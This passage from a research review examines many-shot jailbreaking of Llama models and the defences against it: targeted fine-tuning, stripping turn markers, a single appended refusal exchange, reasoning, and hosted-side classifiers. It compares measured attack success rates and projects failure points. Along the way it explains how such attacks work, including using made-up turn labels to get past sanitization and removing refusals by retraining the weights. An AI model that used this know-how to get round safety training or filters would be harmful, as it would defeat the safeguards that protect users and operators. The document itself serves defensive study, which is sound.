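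None of the three groups ran either test on the 405B model, so the 70B results are the closest available guide to the 405B at full length. They somewhat support Meta's figure for 256 shots, but give reason to doubt that it would hold for a prompt twice as long.

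## Further defences and what they show, April 2025 to 2026

Meta did not publish its long-context safety data, so nobody outside the company can repeat its training exactly. Ackerman and Panickssery came closest in April 2025, when they fine-tuned Meta's 8B instruct model on examples of good behaviour after bad demonstrations, the same basic idea as Meta's training. The fine-tuned model gave almost no harmful answers at 48 shots.

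### Fine-tuning the 8B model again

The new training set had about 4,000 examples. Each attack example contained between 8 and 65 invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions or insulted the user, and ended with the reply the model should give, either a refusal or an answer without insults. Ackerman and Panickssery trained the model only on this last reply, so it wasn't trained to produce the bad ones. They mixed in ordinary conversations and a few number puzzles that a model can solve only by learning from examples in the prompt.

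Half of the attack examples used Llama's own markers for the user's and assistant's turns. The other half put the whole invented conversation inside one user message and used made-up labels instead. Attackers have to use such labels when the company running a model strips the real markers from incoming text, a defence called input sanitization.

The test used 100 requests from each of four sets. Two sets came from the same sources as the training attacks, and two were new. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each reply was appropriate. The table gives the percentage of appropriate replies, with Claude's figure first.

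| Test set | Shots | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Original, markers stripped | Fine-tuned, markers stripped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests, same source as training | 48 | 56 / 54 | 98 / 98 | 99 / 99 | 98 / 97 |
| Harmful requests, new set A | 48 | 71 / 71 | 99 / 99 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Harmful requests, new set B | 28 | 79 / 78 | 96 / 96 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 |
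| Insults, same source as training | 48 | 4 / 3 | 100 / 97 | 27 / 46 | 99 / 98 |

The "original model" is Meta's released 8B instruct model, so its column also tests Meta's own training. On the first set, nearly half of its replies at 48 shots were inappropriate, with only one attempt per request. Without demonstrations, the figure was 5% to 8%. This supports Ma and colleagues, who found the 8B model vulnerable, over Kim and colleagues, who recorded no successes. However, the judges used a loose standard, deciding whether a reply went against typical safety training, not whether it would help anyone do harm. These rates are therefore not directly comparable with those from HarmBench or AdvBench.

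Stripping the markers stopped nearly all the harmful answers even without extra training, but was much less effective against insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect this worked partly because the 8B model was too weak to follow conversations with unfamiliar labels. A more capable model might follow them easily, and sanitization would then protect it less.

### Why the slope flattened

Anthropic's targeted fine-tuning had raised the intercept of the power law and left the exponent largely unchanged, but Ackerman and Panickssery found that fine-tuning also changed the slope. On three of their four sets, the slope after fine-tuning was zero or slightly positive, so further demonstrations no longer made the jailbroken response more likely. On the first set of harmful requests, the slope was still negative but shallow, even though this was one of the sets that shared a source with the training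 data.

They attribute the difference from Anthropic's result to the examples with made-up labels. They write that without these examples, the fine-tuned model "does not generalize beyond its training set". Varied labels may keep a model from learning to refuse only attacks with a familiar layout.

Ackerman and Panickssery give no figures for training without the labels, however, and the two experiments differed in other ways. Anthropic trained on at most 10 shots and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 shots of harmful answers and tested on 48, so their test hardly went beyond the lengths seen in training. They also started from a model that had presumably already had some of Meta's long-context safety training. Any of these differences could have contributed to the flatter slope.

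The result still shows that the limit Anthropic found does not apply to all fine-tuning. A few thousand examples flattened a small model's slope, so Meta could have done the same for the 405B. It evidently had not done so for the 8B, whose slope was clearly negative before the extra training.

Ackerman and Panickssery found that training the model on some of the invented assistant's bad replies too flattened the slopes remarkably well. This was meant to help the model better distinguish its own turns from imitations of them. They abandoned the method because the model might also have learned to write such replies. They also tried adding vectors to the model's internal activations, but this either had no effect on the attack or disrupted normal use of the context as well.

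### What the extra training cost

Ackerman and Panickssery found that the extra training did not make the model refuse too much or stop learning from harmless examples. On 200 harmless prompts that sound harmful, the fine-tuned model refused significantly less often than the original, and it refused harmful prompts at least as often. It did equally well at labelling strings of ones and zeros, a task it could learn only from examples in the prompt. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation, it scored 7.73 out of 10, compared with 7.85 for the original, a difference that chance could easily explain.

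Fine-tuning made the model worse in long, ordinary conversations. Judges comparing the two models' replies side by side preferred the original's 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18% to 23%. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. But its refusals were less generic, so the judges preferred them in most comparisons on one set and more often than the original's on another.

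These conversations also provide some evidence about false refusals, which Meta's Many-shot test did not measure. When the judges saw one reply at a time, they rated the fine-tuned model's replies after long harmless chats appropriate about as often as the original model's. The largest drop, from 78% to 69% on real user conversations, was not statistically significant.

### The projected failure at 256 shots

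The slope on the first set was still negative, so enough shots should eventually make the attack work again. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that jailbreaks on that set begin when the NLL, averaged over the response's tokens, falls to about 1.0. They projected that the fine-tuned model would reach this point at about 2^8 (256) shots, or 32,000 tokens. They wrote that this would be safely out of reach because it is about four times the model's context window, which they put at 8,192 tokens.

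The window is in fact 128,000 tokens. Meta's release post, *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), gives that length for the 8B and 70B models, and the model card that Microsoft republishes as *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* lists it for all three sizes. The smaller number may come from software settings. For example, Mozilla's packaged version of the model, *Meta Llama 3.1 8B Instruct*, uses 8,192 tokens by default but allows 128,000. The prompt at which failure is projected would therefore fill only a quarter of the window, and it has exactly the number of shots in Meta's claim.

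The projection itself is fragile because the line is so flat. The published fit for the fine-tuned model is approximately:

log NLL = 0.10 − 0.011 · log₂(n)

An NLL of 1.0 corresponds to a log NLL of 0. With these rounded values, the line reaches 0 at around 550 shots rather than 256. A slope of −0.013, still within the margin of error, would lower that to about 200.

The log NLL at which jailbreaks begin is just as uncertain. With the markers stripped, the original model's log NLL had already fallen to −0.06 at 48 shots, but the judges rated 99% of its replies appropriate. If jailbreaks began only at −0.06, it would take more than 20,000 shots to jailbreak the fine-tuned model.

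On the less favourable estimate, some attacks would start to succeed at 256 shots, but most would not. At 125 tokens per shot, the full window holds about 1,000 shots, and the fitted line puts the log NLL there at −0.01. Nearly half of the original model's replies were inappropriate at the lower value of −0.11. If the line stays straight, the fine-tuned model should resist most attacks of this kind throughout its window.

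Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledged that the slope could steepen beyond the lengths they tested, but thought this unlikely because Anil and colleagues had seen no such change up to hundreds of shots. Kim and colleagues later found that the 70B model's resistance collapsed as prompts approached the end of the context window, which a straight line fitted to short prompts would not predict. Running the fine-tuned 8B model on 256, 512 and 1,000 shots would show whether its slope changes, and its actual context window is long enough for this test.

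Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* that long contexts can weaken refusals even when their content is harmless, so training on harmful demonstrations may solve only part of the problem.

### One refusal at the end of the prompt

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, proposed SafeEnd, a defence that needs no training. It adds the same single exchange to every prompt, after the user's request and before the model replies. In this exchange, a user asks something harmful and the assistant briefly refuses.

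The idea comes from treating many-shot jailbreaking as something like temporary fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, each harmful example shifts the model's weights slightly. In a prompt, the weights stay fixed, but earlier text changes how the model processes later text. Mathematically, this effect is approximately a small change to the weights that lasts only for that prompt. Harmful demonstrations would then act like small steps of harmful training, and a refusal like a step in the opposite direction.

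Chen and colleagues looked for this effect by recording the 8B model's internal activations for the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations. The activations moved steadily from the region typical of harmful prompts to that typical of harmless ones. This suggests that the effect of the demonstrations accumulates, but other accounts, including the Bayesian law of Arora and colleagues, would also predict a gradual shift.

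The mathematics has a gap. Chen and colleagues approximate the shift in the model's representation Z of a request x as:

ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) · Σ ∇Z(x) ∇Lᵢ

Here N is the number of demonstrations, η is the step size, and ∇Lᵢ is the direction in which training on demonstration i would change the weights. Dividing by N makes the sum an average. If the demonstrations would all change the weights in much the same direction, that average is about as large for 16 demonstrations as for 256, so the formula alone does not explain why more demonstrations make the attack stronger.

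The explanation of the defence has a similar problem. Llama 3.1 is a decoder-only model, so its internal state at each token cannot depend on later tokens. An exchange placed after the request therefore cannot change how the model represents that request. It can affect only the reply, perhaps simply because the reply comes right after a refusal and the model continues that pattern.

The method worked well in tests, whatever the reason. The table shows the success rates that Chen and colleagues measured for many-shot jailbreaking of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

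| Where the refusal exchange went | HarmBench | AdvBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere (no defence) | 63.5 | 74.8 |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| Middle of the demonstrations | 42.5 | 51.2 |
| After the request | 4.2 | 4.5 |

The effect of position may explain why the 20 refusals Anthropic placed before the incoming prompt helped so little. Its written warning worked better, and much of the benefit may have come from the short reminder that followed the prompt.

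SafeEnd barely changed false refusals, which rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test of harmless prompts and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another. Chen and colleagues also compared it with two fine-tuning methods designed for conversations that escalate over several turns, which left attack success rates of 25% and 28% on HarmBench. The comparison did not include fine-tuning on many-shot attacks, so it does not show that SafeEnd beats Ackerman and Panickssery's method.

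The success rate stayed at or below 4.2% from 32 to 256 shots. Chen and colleagues list average prompt lengths of only about 1,600 to 5,300 tokens across a range of models, so it is unclear how well the defence would work in a full context window. They also attribute the undefended HarmBench rate of 63.5% to 32 shots in one place and 64 in another. More importantly, an attacker who knows the fixed exchange could design a prompt around it, and they left testing this to future work.

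### Many-shot attacks on newer models

Chen and colleagues also tested larger models without any added defence, and these resisted many-shot attacks much better than the 8B Llama. At 32 shots, the attacks still succeeded on about 10% of HarmBench requests with both OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 256 shots, the rates were 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model.

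In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI tested whether reasoning helps models resist many-shot attacks. The models, o1-preview and o1-mini, work through a problem in writing before they answer. They were given arithmetic or harder mathematics problems. Part of the prompt, which they were told to ignore, contained demonstrations meant to make them answer wrongly, such as by giving 42 for every problem. The more computation the models used for reasoning, the less often the attack succeeded, although OpenAI had not trained them against it for these tasks.

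Such problems have one right answer, so the model can check what it should do. Requests for harmful information often have no clear boundary, and the results for them were mixed. Zaremba and colleagues found that extra reasoning did not always help against a different attack that kept rewording the request, because the attacker often found a wording that did not clearly break the rules.

Reasoning may also protect downloadable models less than hosted ones. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) reports that more reasoning made smaller open models more resistant to some attacks, but less resistant once an attacker could access the reasoning steps. A company that hosts a model can hide those steps from users, but anyone who runs the weights themselves can read them.

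Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, gives no separate figure for many-shot attacks in its summary of jailbreak results. The summary does include an attack in which another model adapts its messages over several turns, which succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta identified this as a weakness. The figures cannot show whether the Llama 3 mitigation carried over, since an adaptive attacker can change its approach after a failure, while a many-shot prompt is fixed in advance.

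The space available for demonstrations has also grown. Llama 4 Scout, one of Meta's later open models, can process up to 10 million tokens, according to Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E*. That is enough for about 80,000 demonstrations of the length used in Ackerman and Panickssery's projection. A defence that only raises the intercept therefore has to withstand far more demonstrations in such a model than in Llama 3.1.

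### Hosted and downloadable models

A company that runs a model on its own servers controls all of the model's inputs and outputs, so it can strip markers, add SafeEnd's exchange to every prompt, or block a reply. Anthropic runs its Fable 5 model with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect likely misuse, including jailbreak attempts, and stop the main model from responding. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, describes these two later models as the same underlying model, with classifiers added to Fable.

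Such filters can also block harmless requests, which Anthropic accepted when it chose a wide safety margin on cybersecurity for Fable 5.1. A host can adjust that margin as it learns more and respond to new attacks. Before the launch of Muse Spark, outside testers found a handful of working jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them in its Meta AI assistant.

Meta can do this because Muse Spark, unlike Llama, is not downloadable. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the release as proprietary and a concern for developers who had built on Llama's open weights. Meta opened version 1.1 to outside developers through an API, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, but the weights remain on Meta's servers.

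For Llama, Meta can only supply safeguards such as Llama Guard 3 and encourage people to use them. Its demonstration applications for Llama 4 include safeguards by default, according to Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, but people who download the weights can run the model without them.

Ackerman and Panickssery recommend fine-tuning for open models for this reason, but note that anyone with the weights can undo it. Meta promotes further fine-tuning as an advantage of Llama. Someone who wants harmful answers and has the hardware to retrain the model has little need for many-shot jailbreaking, because removing the refusals permanently is more reliable than filling each prompt with demonstrations.

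The training is more useful when the attacker is someone other than the person running the model. For example, a business might build a customer service chatbot on Llama without adding a filter. Its users could send long prompts but not change the weights, so the model's own resistance would be the main obstacle to a many-shot attack.
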